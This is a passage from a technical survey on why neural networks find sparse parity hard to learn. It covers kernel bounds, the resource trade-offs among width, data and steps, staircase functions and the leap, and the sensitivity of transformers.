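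Random signs work because, when every w_i is ±1, a neuron's weighted sum w·x depends only on how many of the products w_i·x_i are −1. Whether that number is odd or even determines the parity of x, up to a fixed sign for each neuron. Each weighted sum therefore already determines the parity, and training only has to combine the neurons' outputs. Gaussian weights vary in size, so the weighted sum reflects that number only approximately.

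Abbe and colleagues also added Gaussian noise to the random signs. Learning still works if the noise has a standard deviation of up to about 1/n, and their analysis indicates that it fails above some constant level. Whether it works between those levels is an open question. The trick depends on nearly all the bits being relevant, so the hardness results for cases such as k = n/2 still apply.

### Learning with fewer examples than a kernel method

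A kernel method fits a weighted sum of features that are fixed before training. A neural network does nearly the same if its weights barely move during training. Theorists call the corresponding method the neural tangent kernel, and it has one feature for each weight, which is the rate at which the network's output changes with that weight.

Fixed features fit parity poorly because there are so many orthogonal parities to cover. A ReLU network with 50 inputs and 10 hidden neurons has about 520 adjustable numbers, so its tangent kernel has about 520 features, but there are 19,600 parities of three bits. Weighted sums of 520 features can explain at most 520/19,600 of the variance of a three-bit parity on average, or under 3%. The small networks that learned parity must therefore have changed their features during training.

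Any fixed kernel also needs around n^k examples to learn k-sparse parity with low error, according to a proof cited in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023). The proof by Barak and colleagues uses more, about n^(k+1), but has the advantage that the network's width doesn't depend on n.

*SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Glasgow, 2023) proves that a two-layer ReLU network can learn XOR from about n examples, up to logarithmic factors, compared with about n² for the tangent kernel. The proof covers standard training, in which minibatch SGD updates both layers at the same time, starting from small random weights. It assumes that the inputs are uniformly random bits and the labels are correct.

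In the first of two training phases, the output is close to zero, so the neurons hardly affect one another. If the label is x₁x₂ and a neuron has a positive output weight, the gradient for w₁ is the switch's coefficient on x₂, which is roughly proportional to w₂. The gradient for w₂ is likewise proportional to w₁. The two weights therefore reinforce each other, and their sum grows exponentially. The sum starts at about 1/√n of the neuron's total weight, so it takes only about log n time to become dominant.

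In the second phase, the weights of neurons with a strong signal grow faster than those of other neurons. A strong signal gives a neuron a larger output weight, which increases the gradient for its input weights. This feedback amplifies these neurons until they dominate the output, so it is enough for a small fraction of neurons to have a strong signal when the phase begins.

About 2 log₂ n examples are enough to identify a pair among n bits, so n examples is still a lot. But Glasgow's training method would work equally well if we rotated the input space, so it can't exploit the fact that the relevant directions line up with individual inputs. Any method with this property needs about n examples. The theorem is also asymptotic, since it guarantees an error of ε only when n is exponentially large in a power of 1/ε.

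*Neuron Block Dynamics for XOR Classification with Zero-Margin* (Braun and Imaizumi, 2026) extends the result from bits to Gaussian numbers, where the label depends on whether the first two have the same sign. Many examples then lie very close to the boundary between the classes. About n examples are still enough, and the neurons gather into four groups of nearly equal strength, one for each diagonal direction in the plane of x₁ and x₂. The bound on the loss falls only like 1/√(log log n), which is about 0.6 even when n is a million, ignoring constants. The result is stronger for examples farther from the boundary, which the trained network classifies correctly with a probability approaching 1.

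*Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (Kou, Gu and colleagues, 2024) shows that a network can learn k-bit parity from about n^(k−1) correctly labeled examples, for k up to about √n. The network has 2^Θ(k) neurons with the nonlinear function z^k. Its trained weights start at ±1, and its output weights are random signs that stay fixed.

The function z^k makes the Fourier gap as clean as possible. Its derivative is k·z^(k−1), and (w·x)^(k−1) expands into products of at most k − 1 different bits. The order-(k + 1) coefficients are therefore exactly zero, and so are the average gradients for the irrelevant weights. For a relevant weight, the average gradient is, up to sign, k! times the product of the other k − 1 relevant weights. The gradients from individual examples still vary randomly around these averages, so the method needs batches of about n^(k−1) examples.

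Kou and colleagues train with sign SGD, which moves each weight up or down by a fixed amount, depending on the sign of its gradient. Their version skips this update for any weight whose gradient is below a threshold. Each step also shrinks all the weights by a fixed proportion. In the useful neurons, the sign updates offset this shrinkage for the relevant weights, while the irrelevant ones shrink to near zero within about log n steps.

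What remains approximates a network with one neuron for each pattern of signs on the k relevant bits. For k = 2, that network computes

2(x₁ + x₂)² − 2(x₁ − x₂)² = 8x₁x₂,

which always has the same sign as the XOR. Each example provides a gradient for n weights per neuron, so the total comes to around n^k numbers for fixed k. This matches the statistical query lower bound up to logarithmic factors.

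Some methods need even fewer examples but much more computation. Kou and colleagues cite one from 2023, mean-field Langevin dynamics, that learns from about n examples regardless of k. The numbers of neurons and steps it needs both grow exponentially with n.

### Data, width, time and luck

Edelman and colleagues turn the statistical query bound into a statement about four resources. Some parity stays out of reach of gradient training if

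(number of weights × number of steps × number of examples) / (probability of success)

is below about half the number of candidate sets, ignoring logarithmic factors. The number of examples enters through the precision of the gradient, and the bound allows for worst-case errors within that precision. A shortage of one resource can be made up with another. Accepting a low probability of success and restarting many times is one way to do this.

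Edelman and colleagues reduce the data needed by using a wider network in which each neuron starts with only s nonzero weights. With n = 100 inputs, k = 4 relevant bits and s = 10, a random choice of 10 inputs includes all four relevant ones about once in 19,000 draws, so the network has to be very wide to contain a neuron with all four. But for that neuron, finding the four bits among 10 inputs takes about 1,000 times fewer examples than finding them among 100. Edelman and colleagues call these neurons winning lottery tickets, borrowing a term for small parts of a network that happen to start with good weights.

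The theorem for this method applies when k is even, the labels are correct and s is well above k. A second theorem covers s < k, where a neuron that happens to start with some of the relevant bits has to find only the rest. It shows that one step produces a part of the network that approximates the parity, but doesn't show that further training uses that part.

The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. Its theorems all assume correct labels, although the analysis by Barak and colleagues extends to random label noise. The inputs are uniformly random bits in every row except the last.

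| Result | Task | Training method | Hidden neurons | Examples | Other assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel methods | k-sparse parity | linear fit to fixed features | about n^k for the tangent kernel | at least n^k | none on the choice of kernel |
| Barak and colleagues | k-sparse parity, k even | SGD: one large step on the first layer, then output weights only | 2^Θ(k) | n^(k+1) | ReLU, starting weights ±1 |
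| Edelman and colleagues | k-sparse parity, k even | gradient descent on a fixed data set | (n/s)^k | s^(k−1) · n² | ReLU, s starting weights of 1 per neuron, the rest 0 |
| Kou and colleagues | k-sparse parity | sign SGD on the first layer | 2^Θ(k) | n^(k−1) | z^k, starting weights ±1, k up to about √n |
| Glasgow | XOR | minibatch SGD on both layers | at least a power of log n | n | ReLU, small random starting weights |
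| Braun and Imaizumi | XOR of two signs | minibatch SGD on both layers | polynomial in n | n | ReLU, Gaussian inputs |

Sparse starting weights reduce the data needed but not the total work, measured as the product of neurons, examples and inputs. For Edelman and colleagues, this product is about n^(k+3)/s, so a small s, which requires the least data, increases the total work. For Kou and colleagues, the product is about n^k.

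Edelman and colleagues tested the trade-offs in about 200,000 training runs, with 10 to 100,000 hidden neurons and data sets of 100 to a million examples. Wider networks succeeded more often, from fewer examples and in fewer steps. Sparse starting weights helped in all three respects, and two nonzero weights per neuron worked best. In earlier experiments, extra width soon stopped speeding up training, but the supply of new examples was unlimited. When data are scarce, neurons with lucky starting weights matter more, and a wide network has more of them.

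The same two changes also helped on 16 standard classification tasks with tabular data. Wider networks generally did better on small samples, and sparse starting weights sometimes improved results further. On some tasks, the networks outperformed well-tuned random forests, which are usually hard to beat on such data. Edelman and colleagues describe these tests as preliminary.

In some of the parity runs, larger data sets lowered the success rate and slowed training, although this effect disappeared in wider networks. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) reports a related effect in transformers trained on parities of half of their input bits, where a larger data set could lower the final accuracy if the number of training steps was fixed. Accuracy on the training data was low too, so the transformers were learning slowly rather than overfitting. The effect shrank, but didn't vanish, when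 the number of steps grew with the data set. Fully connected networks improved steadily with more data, but the comparison is loose because the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and used different training settings.

### Why discovery takes more width than the answer

A network needs only about k neurons to compute the parity of k bits once it is known which bits matter. In *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026) ask how much more width it needs to discover those bits. Instead of counting neurons, they measure effective width, which is the number of independent functions needed to approximate every hidden neuron's output as a weighted sum. Neurons that compute nearly the same thing add little to it.

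Their model of training allows a small worst-case error in each gradient and assumes that the first layer stays fixed if all the gradients it receives are zero. If the effective width is too low for the precision of the gradients, some parities produce gradients that are indistinguishable from zero, and the network never starts to learn them. For parity, they use a version of effective width that ignores the signs of the weights, because flipping signs doesn't change the size of the gradient signal. If we treat N examples as giving a precision of about 1/√N, the requirement becomes

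N × effective width ≈ n^(k−1),

up to logarithmic factors. At one extreme, about k neurons are enough if the gradients are precise enough to require n^(k−1) examples. At the other, about n^(k−1) different neurons make the hidden bits visible even in rough gradients.

Under this measure, a million neurons whose starting weights are all ±1 count as one, because they differ only in their signs. This may help explain why extra neurons sped up learning so little in Barak and colleagues' width experiments, although those experiments used ordinary random weights, which vary somewhat more.

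Singh and colleagues tested the idea with k = 3 and n = 5, 7, 9 and 11. The theory predicts that effective width, summed over training steps, should grow like n². When they divided the sums by n², the results for the four sizes roughly coincided. Effective width at any one moment was less informative, because some successful networks had a low effective width throughout training and took longer to learn.

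With n = 10, networks kept fitting the training data faster as effective width increased, but beyond a certain point they did well on new data no sooner. Singh and colleagues suggest that a highly varied first layer lets the output weights fit the training examples quickly, which leaves little error to drive the search for the hidden bits.

The evidence is limited because sizes from 5 to 11 are too small to distinguish n² reliably from nearby powers, and the experiments measure only an upper bound on effective width. The formula also assumes that information from successive steps adds up as if the network weren't changing, and that ignoring signs is appropriate for ordinary training. Singh and colleagues prove a weaker bound without the second assumption, with n^(k−2) in place of n^(k−1).

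Another approach predicts when a particular network will succeed. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) replaces the interactions between neurons with their average effect and calculates the error for each combination of data set size and training noise. The basic version detects when learning starts, but blurs and shifts the boundary between failure and success. With one extra set of parameters, the model closely matches the boundary seen in networks trained on k-sparse parity. It also reproduces a range in which moderate noise reduces the number of examples needed.

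All these requirements depend on the input bits being independent. *Learning with Shallow Neural Networks on Cluster-Structured Features* (2026) studies inputs that fall into clusters, each tied to a hidden variable. The label is the parity of three hidden variables. With 200 or more inputs, a ReLU network with 1,000 hidden neurons, trained with ordinary SGD, needed about the same number of examples regardless of how many inputs there were. Adding inputs to this task doesn't add hidden variables, so there are no extra candidate sets to search.

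## When do simpler terms help a network learn a complex one?

A network can learn a high-order term much faster if the function also has simpler terms over some of the same bits. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, compare two functions of the same four hidden bits:

- a staircase, x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄, in which each term adds one bit to the term before it
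- the four-bit parity, x₁x₂x₃x₄

The staircase and the parity both contain a term of order 4, so a kernel method needs about n⁴ examples to learn either. Online SGD, which uses one new example per step, should learn the staircase in about n steps and the parity in about n³. For n = 100, ignoring constants, that is roughly a hundred steps for the staircase and a million for the parity.

### Finding one bit at a time

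The difference comes from the gradient for each weight wᵢ. Near the start of training, this gradient is again, up to sign, the average of y·xᵢ times the neuron's on-off switch. Suppose there are 101 inputs and the starting weights are ±1, as in the earlier XOR example.

For the staircase, multiplying the term x₁ by x₁ gives 1, so the gradient for w₁ contains the average of the switch, which is 0.5. This strong signal makes w₁ grow immediately. The gradient for w₂ comes mainly from x₁x₂ and equals the switch's coefficient on x₁. This coefficient starts at 0.04, because x₁ is one of 101 bits with equal influence. It rises to 0.34 when w₁ reaches 10, because x₁ then has about as much influence on the weighted sum as the other 100 bits together.

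Once w₁ and w₂ are large, the term x₁x₂x₃ gives w₃ a strong gradient. The size of this gradient depends on the switch's coefficient on x₁x₂. In a neuron with a bias of 10, that coefficient rises from about 0.002 to 0.13 as w₁ and w₂ grow from 1 to 10. The network then learns the weight on the last bit in the same way.

The four-bit parity has no term that could start this process. The gradient for each relevant weight is the switch's coefficient on the other three bits, 0.0004, and it stays small until the weights on those bits have grown.

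Even the staircase takes about n steps to learn, because each example also randomly changes all n weights. After t steps, w₁ has grown in proportion to t, while the random changes have a combined size of about √(tn). The growth of w₁ exceeds this only when t is larger than about n.

### The leap

A function can have this advantage without being a perfect staircase. *The merged-staircase property* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2022) shows that the advantage depends on how many new bits each term adds to all the earlier terms combined. A function has the merged-staircase property if its terms can be ordered so that each adds at most one new bit. For example, x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₄ has the property, but x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ does not, because x₃x₄ adds two new bits wherever it comes in the order.

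They prove that a very wide two-layer network can learn a function from a number of examples proportional to n only if it has this property. The property is also sufficient for almost all choices of coefficients. The exceptions come from symmetry. For example, swapping x₁ with x₂ and x₃ with x₄ leaves x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₄ unchanged. If each neuron's four input weights start near zero, its weights on x₁ and x₂ stay equal during training. The network must then give x₁x₃ and x₂x₃ the same coefficient, even though only x₁x₃ appears in the function. Slightly different coefficients on x₁ and x₂ would make the two weights diverge.

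The leap extends this idea to functions that add several bits at once. For a given order of the terms, we count the new bits in each term and take the largest count. The leap is the smallest result that any order gives. Three examples show how to compute it:

- In x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆x₇, the terms add 1, 2 and 4 new bits. Bits 4 to 7 occur only in the last term, so no other order does better, and the leap is 4.
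- In x₁x₂x₃ + x₃x₄ + x₄, the terms add 3, 1 and 0 new bits as written. In reverse order they add 1, 1 and 2, so the leap is 2.
- In x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₄, the single bits add one each and the product adds none. The leap is 1, although no term has order 2 or 3.

The majority vote of three bits also has leap 1, because its expansion includes each bit as a term on its own. A parity of k bits has leap k, the highest possible for a function of k bits.

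The 2023 paper conjectures that online SGD needs about n^max(leap − 1, 1) steps, up to logarithmic factors. The conjecture covers fully connected networks with random starting weights that favor no direction, trained with squared error on uniformly random bits or Gaussian inputs. The number of relevant variables has to stay fixed as n grows, and the conjecture again allows for rare exceptions in the coefficients. For functions of four bits it gives these figures:

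| Function | Leap | Steps of online SGD | Examples for a kernel method |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 1 | n | n⁴ |
| x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 2 | n | n⁴ |
| x₁ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 3 | n² | n⁴ |
| x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 4 | n³ | n⁴ |

Adding the term x₁x₂ to the four-bit parity reduces the number of training steps from about n³ to about n. Adding x₁ instead helps less, because the network still has to learn the other three bits together.

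The leap also matters for methods other than neural networks. *Iteratively reweighted kernel machines efficiently learn sparse functions* (2025) studies a kernel method that repeatedly changes the weight of each input and refits the data. With slightly more than n^p examples, the method learns the largest part of the function with leap at most p in a constant number of rounds. For instance, it can learn all but the last term of x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₃x₄x₆ from slightly more than n examples.

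### What the proof covers

Abbe and colleagues prove the upper half of the conjecture, that this many steps are enough, in a restricted setting:

- The inputs are Gaussian numbers, not bits.
- The network has two layers and a smooth activation function.
- Training adjusts the first layer alone and then the output weights. After every first-layer step, it also rescales or caps the weights so that they can't grow too large.
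- The function is a sum of nested products, such as x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅, and each product adds at least two new variables.

In this setting the network reaches low error in about n^(leap − 1) steps. The proof also shows why progress is hard to see from the network's output. When the target is a single product of k variables and first-layer training stops earlier by a logarithmic factor, a network with few neurons can't explain more than about (log n)/n^k of the variance, whatever its output weights.

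They don't prove that ordinary SGD, which trains both layers together, achieves the same on random bits, or that deeper networks do. The claim that fewer steps are never enough is also unproved, but they do have a lower bound for correlational SQ algorithms, which receive only noisy averages of the label times a function of the input. On random bits, these algorithms need a number of queries that grows at least like n^leap. For leaps of 2 or more, this matches the total computation in the conjecture, since each of the n^(leap − 1) steps updates n weights per neuron. But the bound doesn't strictly apply to online SGD, which uses single examples with no added noise.

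### Error that falls in stages

If the theory is right, the error should fall once for each leap and stay almost flat in between. Abbe and colleagues tested this with a function of 14 hidden bits among n = 100:

x₁ + x₁⋯x₅ + x₁⋯x₉ + x₁⋯x₁₄

The function's four terms add 1, 4, 4 and 5 new bits in turn. When a two-layer network of 300 neurons was trained on this function with online SGD, adjusting both layers at once, the error fell in separate drops, one for each term. The theory gives about n steps for the first term, n³ for each of the next two and n⁴ for the last. The last term, a product of 14 bits, should therefore take around 10⁸ steps, compared with 10²⁶ if it were the whole function.

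A run at a single value of n can't confirm these exponents, but it shows that the stages appear even without the special training steps the proof requires. In another experiment, five-layer networks learned x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁⋯x₆ with n = 50, 100, 200 and 400. The plateaus became more pronounced as n grew, as we would expect if finding new bits takes up more and more of the training time.

Mathematicians have proved some of this for ordinary joint training of both layers, though for simpler functions. Gerbelot and Mourrat (2026), in *Singular Perturbations and Hierarchical Learning in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, study an infinitely wide network whose target depends on a single direction in the input. If the second layer trains much faster than the first, the network learns the constant part of the target first and the linear part next, at times that can be calculated. When it begins to learn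 the quadratic part, a small fraction of the neurons grows strongly while the rest adjust to preserve what the network has already learned. The earlier terms therefore still affect training after the network has fitted them, so a theory that drops them at that point gives the wrong dynamics.

*A "feature ODE" describing the learning behavior of shallow MLPs* (Turnbull, Ottlik and Simon, 2026) predicts the stages with a much cruder model. It replaces the neurons with a list of all products of the network's rescaled inputs, which reduces training to equations for a few numbers. On staircases with one, two or three terms, the predicted loss falls in one step per term, and the loss of real two-layer networks roughly matches this prediction. The inputs are Gaussian variables with unequal variances, so the pattern doesn't depend on all inputs having the same scale. The model has no individual neurons,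 and it predicts the loss less well for functions on which neurons specialize strongly.

After a network identifies the relevant variables, it still has to learn how they combine. In one experiment by Abbe and colleagues, a two-layer network with Gaussian inputs quickly identified the variables in x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ but then had trouble fitting the three terms. A five-layer network fitted them faster and better. They also point out that a function with leap 1 can still be hard to learn if it depends on many bits. One example is a weighted sum of k bits plus a parity over some of them. The single-bit terms let the network identify all k bits, but it still has to learn the parity, which may be difficult when k is large.

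### Inputs that reveal the hidden bits

The leap of a parity is high only because its input bits are independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1. *Learning Parities with Neural Networks* (Daniely and Malach, 2020) changes half of the examples so that the k relevant bits are either all +1 or all −1, while the other bits remain random. For odd k, the product of k equal bits is the same as each bit, so every relevant bit matches the label in these examples. Over all the examples, a relevant bit matches the label 75% of the time and an irrelevant bit 50%.

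This is enough for gradient descent to separate the relevant bits from the others in one step. Some neurons learn nearly equal weights on the relevant bits and almost none on the others, so their weighted sums depend on how many relevant bits are 1, and the output layer can compute the parity from that count. The other half of the examples is still uniformly random, so the network has to represent a real order-k interaction. Daniely and Malach prove that methods with fixed features can't do this unless the number of features or the size of their weights is exponential in k. Their guarantee for networks requires k to be below about n^(1/10), so even k = 3 would need around 59,000 input bits, ignoring constants.

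Independent bits also reveal the hidden set if they are biased. If each bit averages μ instead of zero, the covariance with the label is μ^(k−1)(1 − μ²) for a relevant bit and zero for an irrelevant one. For k = 10 and μ = 0.5, the relevant bit's covariance is about 0.0015. Detecting it takes roughly half a million examples, a number that grows only logarithmically with n. With μ = 0.9, the covariance rises to 0.07 and starts to become detectable with a few hundred examples. With uniform bits and k = 10, online SGD would need about n⁹ steps, or 10¹⁸ for n = 100.

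This suggests a curriculum, in which training starts with examples that make the relevant bits easy to find. *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning* (2023) proves that a network can learn parities when certain examples come first but fail when the same examples come in random order. Its experiments suggest that other functions with large leaps behave similarly. Another approach is to add the missing steps to the labels. In *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, Kim and Suzuki (2024) prove that a transformer can learn parity in one gradient update if training also supervises the intermediate parities.

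A staircase function has a similar effect without a teacher. Its labels already include the simple terms, which SGD learns first because their gradients are larger.

### Other losses and repeated examples

The conjecture assumes squared error. With that loss, the label enters the gradient only as a factor, so training measures correlations with the label itself. It can't measure correlations with the label's square, for example, and these are sometimes much more informative. Consider

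y = x₁x₂x₃x₄ + x₂x₃x₄ + x₁x₃x₄ + x₁x₂x₄.

Its smallest terms have three bits, so the leap is 3. But squaring it cancels most of the bits:

y² = 4 + 2(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃).

An algorithm that can use y² finds x₁, x₂ and x₃ one at a time, and then needs only x₄.

*On the Complexity of Learning Sparse Functions with Statistical and Gradient Queries* (Joshi, Misiakiewicz and Srebro, 2024) shows that changing the loss can provide this access. It defines a separate leap for each loss. The gradient of the absolute loss, |output − y|, depends only on whether the label is above or below the output. As the output varies, these comparisons contain the same information as arbitrary functions of the label, so the leap falls to its value for unrestricted SQ algorithms. For some functions of k bits, the leap falls from k − 1 to 1, as in the example above.

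Using the same examples more than once can have a similar effect, even with squared error. A training step moves a neuron's weights by an amount proportional to the label. When the same example is used again, the neuron's weighted sum has shifted in proportion to the label, and the activation function turns this shift into a nonlinear function of the label. *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (2024) showed that reusing examples lets networks get past the limit set by the leap and learn some functions from about n examples in a constant number of steps.

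In *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove a stronger result for multi-index models, whose labels depend on a few unknown directions in the input. They show that a two-layer network can learn many polynomials of this kind from little more than n examples, in about n² time. No method could be much faster, because reading the data already takes that long.

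The training method reuses one data set for many steps on the first layer. Each step multiplies a neuron's weights by the same matrix, which is averaged over the examples and is largest in the relevant directions. Too few steps leave random noise in the weights, while too many make all the neurons line up with the strongest direction and lose the others. The best number of steps grows only like √(log n). With a single step, the guarantee requires about n² examples.

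The result assumes Gaussian inputs and a loss that gives a signal in all the relevant directions at once. It doesn't cover functions where the network can detect some directions only after finding others. Whether this signal exists can depend on the loss. For a sum of two fourth-degree polynomials, one in each of two variables, the Huber loss (squared for small errors and linear for large ones) provides it, but squared error does not.

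Changing the loss or repeating examples doesn't reduce the leap of a parity on uniformly random bits. As in the argument about statistical queries, every function of a ±1 label is a constant plus a multiple of the label, so these methods provide no new correlations. Joshi and colleagues prove more generally that the correlational and unrestricted leaps are equal whenever there are only two labels.

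Gaussian inputs vary in magnitude, unlike ±1 bits, and this variation can help identify the relevant variables. If y is the product of four independent standard Gaussian variables, y tends to have a large magnitude when those variables do. As a result, the average of y²x₁² is 3 if x₁ is one of the four, compared with 1 for an irrelevant variable. For ±1 bits, both averages are 1 because every squared value is 1.

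Reusing data might still reduce the number of examples needed to learn parity. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that with repeated passes over the data, about n^(leap/2) examples are the fewest that could suffice for leaps of 2 or more. For the four-bit parity, this would be about n² examples instead of n³.

### Staircases that need depth

When all n bits matter, a network may know every relevant bit and still not know which products of them are in the function. Ren, Wang and Lee (2026), in *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks*, study functions for which depth solves this problem. With n = 16, one of them is a weighted sum of

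- eight pairs, x₁x₂, x₃x₄ and so on up to x₁₅x₁₆
- four products of four bits, each made from two neighboring pairs
- two products of eight bits
- the product of all 16 bits.

Each of the four levels accounts for a quarter of the variance. The leap is only 2, because the pairs already contain every bit. But the network has to find the 15 products that are present among 65,536 possible ones.

A deep network can find the pairs in its first layer, multiply them to get products of four bits in the next, and keep doubling the number of bits with each layer, so it needs about log₂ n layers. Each layer has to consider only products of at most two items from the 16 bits and the terms already found, which is fewer than 500 candidates. For n = 1,024, there are about 2 million candidates, while the number of possible products has more than 300 digits.

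Ren and colleagues call the general class hierarchical staircase functions. Every term is a product of at most D factors, for some constant D, and each factor is either a single bit or a simpler term of the same function. Terms can therefore grow much faster than in an ordinary staircase, where each term adds one bit. The parity of all n bits on its own isn't in the class when n is larger than D, because it has no simpler terms to build on.

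They prove that a deep network can learn such functions with an amount of data and computation polynomial in n, as long as the function has a polynomial number of terms and none of the coefficients is too small. Each layer starts with all the allowed products, and training adjusts their coefficients one at a time on new examples. Training then sets the small coefficients to zero, and the remaining terms become inputs to the next layer. If two combinations give the same product, the first one trained fits that product's contribution to the label, which leaves the second with nothing to fit, so it is removed.

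They prove that shallow networks, with a constant number of layers and polynomial width, cannot approximate the functions built by repeated pairing. When n is large enough, the root-mean-square error is at least 1/4 for a target with variance 1, so at least 1/16 of the variance remains unexplained. This is because every such network is close to a polynomial whose degree grows only like a power of log n, while at least a third of the target's variance is in products of √n or more bits, which are orthogonal to every polynomial of degree below √n.

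This lower bound assumes smooth activation functions and limits the size of the weights. Both assumptions matter, because a ReLU network with one hidden layer and large enough weights can compute the parity of n bits with n + 1 neurons. The learning result applies to networks whose layers multiply their inputs by design, trained with a special procedure instead of ordinary SGD. So the theorem shows that depth can make these functions learnable, but leaves open whether standard deep networks learn them this way.

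### Does real data resemble a staircase?

Abbe and colleagues describe a common conjecture that deep learning works because data has hierarchical structure. Their experiments and those of Turnbull and colleagues all use synthetic functions, so they show how networks behave when a function has a staircase, but not whether real tasks contain one.

Exact leaps above 1 are probably rare in real data, since they require some coefficients to be exactly zero. But a very small nonzero coefficient may speed up learning very little. Adding 0.01 × (x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃) to the four-bit parity lowers its leap from 4 to 1, but the signal from these terms is 100 times weaker than in a full staircase, so it takes about 10,000 times as many steps to detect. With n = 100, this is 10,000 × 100 = 1 million steps, the same as for the parity alone. With n = 1,000, it is 10 million steps, compared with 1 billion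 for the parity alone.

For real tasks, we therefore need to know how large the simpler terms are. The most relevant evidence is the ProxySPEX measurements, in which large interactions usually came with large terms over subsets of the same inputs. A network could learn a function with this pattern in many ways by starting with simple terms and building up to complex ones.

However, these measurements describe trained models, not the data they learned from. SGD learns a complex term much more easily when simpler terms lead to it, so a trained model could look like a staircase even if the task also contained isolated high-order terms that it never learned.

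## Why do transformers struggle with parity, and what do written steps change?

Transformers can learn the parity of a few hidden bits, but they have great difficulty with the parity of a long string in which every bit counts. That task has no hidden set of bits to find, so part of the difficulty must come from how transformers combine their inputs, mainly through attention. At each position, an attention head gives every input position a weight that depends on how well the activations at the two positions match. The weights add up to 1, and the head outputs the weighted average of the activations, which a small fully connected network then processes.

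Flipping one of n bits usually changes such an average by only about 1/n. To compute parity, the transformer has to turn that small change into a reversal of its answer. Recurrent networks don't have this problem because they read one bit at a time and update a stored state, and they easily learn the parity of a whole string.

### Sensitivity

The sensitivity of a function at a given input is the number of single-bit flips that change its output, and its average sensitivity is the average of this number over all inputs. The parity of n bits has average sensitivity n, the maximum. A function that copies one bit has average sensitivity 1, and a majority vote has about 0.8√n. With 101 bits, the average sensitivity is about 8 for majority and 101 for parity.

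The Fourier coefficients give the same number. For a function with outputs of ±1,

average sensitivity = Σ_S |S| · c_S²,

where |S| is the number of bits in S. AND has a squared coefficient of 1/4 on each single bit and on the pair, so its average sensitivity is 1/4 + 1/4 + 2/4 = 1. XOR's is 2. A function is therefore highly sensitive if much of its variance comes from high-order terms.

### Representing parity and learning it

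Transformers can represent parity. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) proves that a single attention layer on its own needs exactly k heads to compute the parity of k bits. In its construction, each head contributes a ratio of two linear functions of the number of ones. A sum of k such ratios can change sign k times, which is just enough to alternate between the two answers as the number of ones goes from 0 to k. In 2022, David Chiang and Peter Cholak built a transformer by hand that computes parity at every input length, but they found that training did not reach such a solution in practice.

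Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, explain this gap by looking at the weights near a solution. Since averaging shrinks the effect of each bit, a sensitive transformer has to amplify small differences. It can do so with large weights or with layer normalization, a standard operation that divides the activations at each position by their standard deviation. If the standard deviation is tiny, the division magnifies small differences enormously. Hahn and Rofin prove that

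(a factor that grows with the weights) × (average squared magnification)

must be at least about the average sensitivity divided by √(n log n). For parity this bound grows roughly like √n, so longer inputs require larger weights or more magnification. For majority and for copying one bit, it doesn't grow.

Solutions that depend on extreme magnification are fragile, because a slight change to the weights changes the magnification a lot. Suppose we add a random change of some fixed size, however small, to the weights of a transformer that outputs ±1. On long enough inputs, the mean squared change in its output is at least the average sensitivity divided by the input length n, minus a term that shrinks exponentially with width. For parity, this bound is close to 1, which is the mean squared error of a network that always outputs 0. For majority, the bound approaches zero, so it doesn't predict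 any fragility.

A transformer that computes parity on long inputs therefore sits in a very steep minimum of the loss, where small changes to the weights make it compute something quite different. This also helps explain why transformers that learn parity on short strings fail on longer ones. Even if some set of weights works at every length, a tiny deviation from it makes the answer wrong once the string is long enough.

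Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits, with ten random starts for each function and length, and measured how steep the loss was around the minima that successful runs reached. The minima for parity became steadily steeper as the strings got longer. The minima for three other tasks (majority, copying the first bit, and averaging the bits) were orders of magnitude flatter and changed little with length. In 39 successful runs on 25-bit parity, the steepness jumped just as the loss fell to zero.

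The theorem applies to very long inputs and to encoders, in which every position can attend to every other. Most language models are decoders, in which each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. The theorem also does not prove that training fails, because it concerns the shape of the loss, not the path that training takes. It has little bearing on k-sparse parity with a fixed k, because the average sensitivity is then k, and k/n approaches zero as n grows.

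### A bias toward simple functions

If steep minima are hard to reach, a transformer that can fit its training data in several ways should tend to learn a less sensitive function. Hahn and Rofin tested this with random functions of 10 bits. They trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible inputs, then used the trained models to label all 1,024. The resulting functions were less sensitive than the originals, and new transformers trained on them ended up in flatter minima.

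This bias can help when the data are noisy. Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Trapped by Simplicity*, compared transformers with LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), a common kind of recurrent network. They computed each label from a clean input, then flipped each input bit at random with a fixed probability and trained the networks on the noisy inputs with the original labels. They then tested on clean inputs to see whether the networks had learned the original function. They trained each kind of network 300 times per task, varying the starting weights and training settings.

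With 2,000 training examples and even modest noise, the best of the 300 LSTMs did worse than the median transformer at learning the majority vote of 5 bits among 20 or 40. Most runs of both architectures failed to learn the parity of 4 bits among 20. On that task, LSTMs and transformers succeeded about equally often without noise, but transformers succeeded more often with it.

Parity and majority votes over an odd number of bits are special cases, however, because the original function is also the best way to predict the label from noisy bits. For parity, randomly flipping input bits has the same effect as randomly flipping labels. If each of four relevant bits flips with probability 5%, the label disagrees with the parity of the noisy bits 17% of the time, but that parity is still the best guess.

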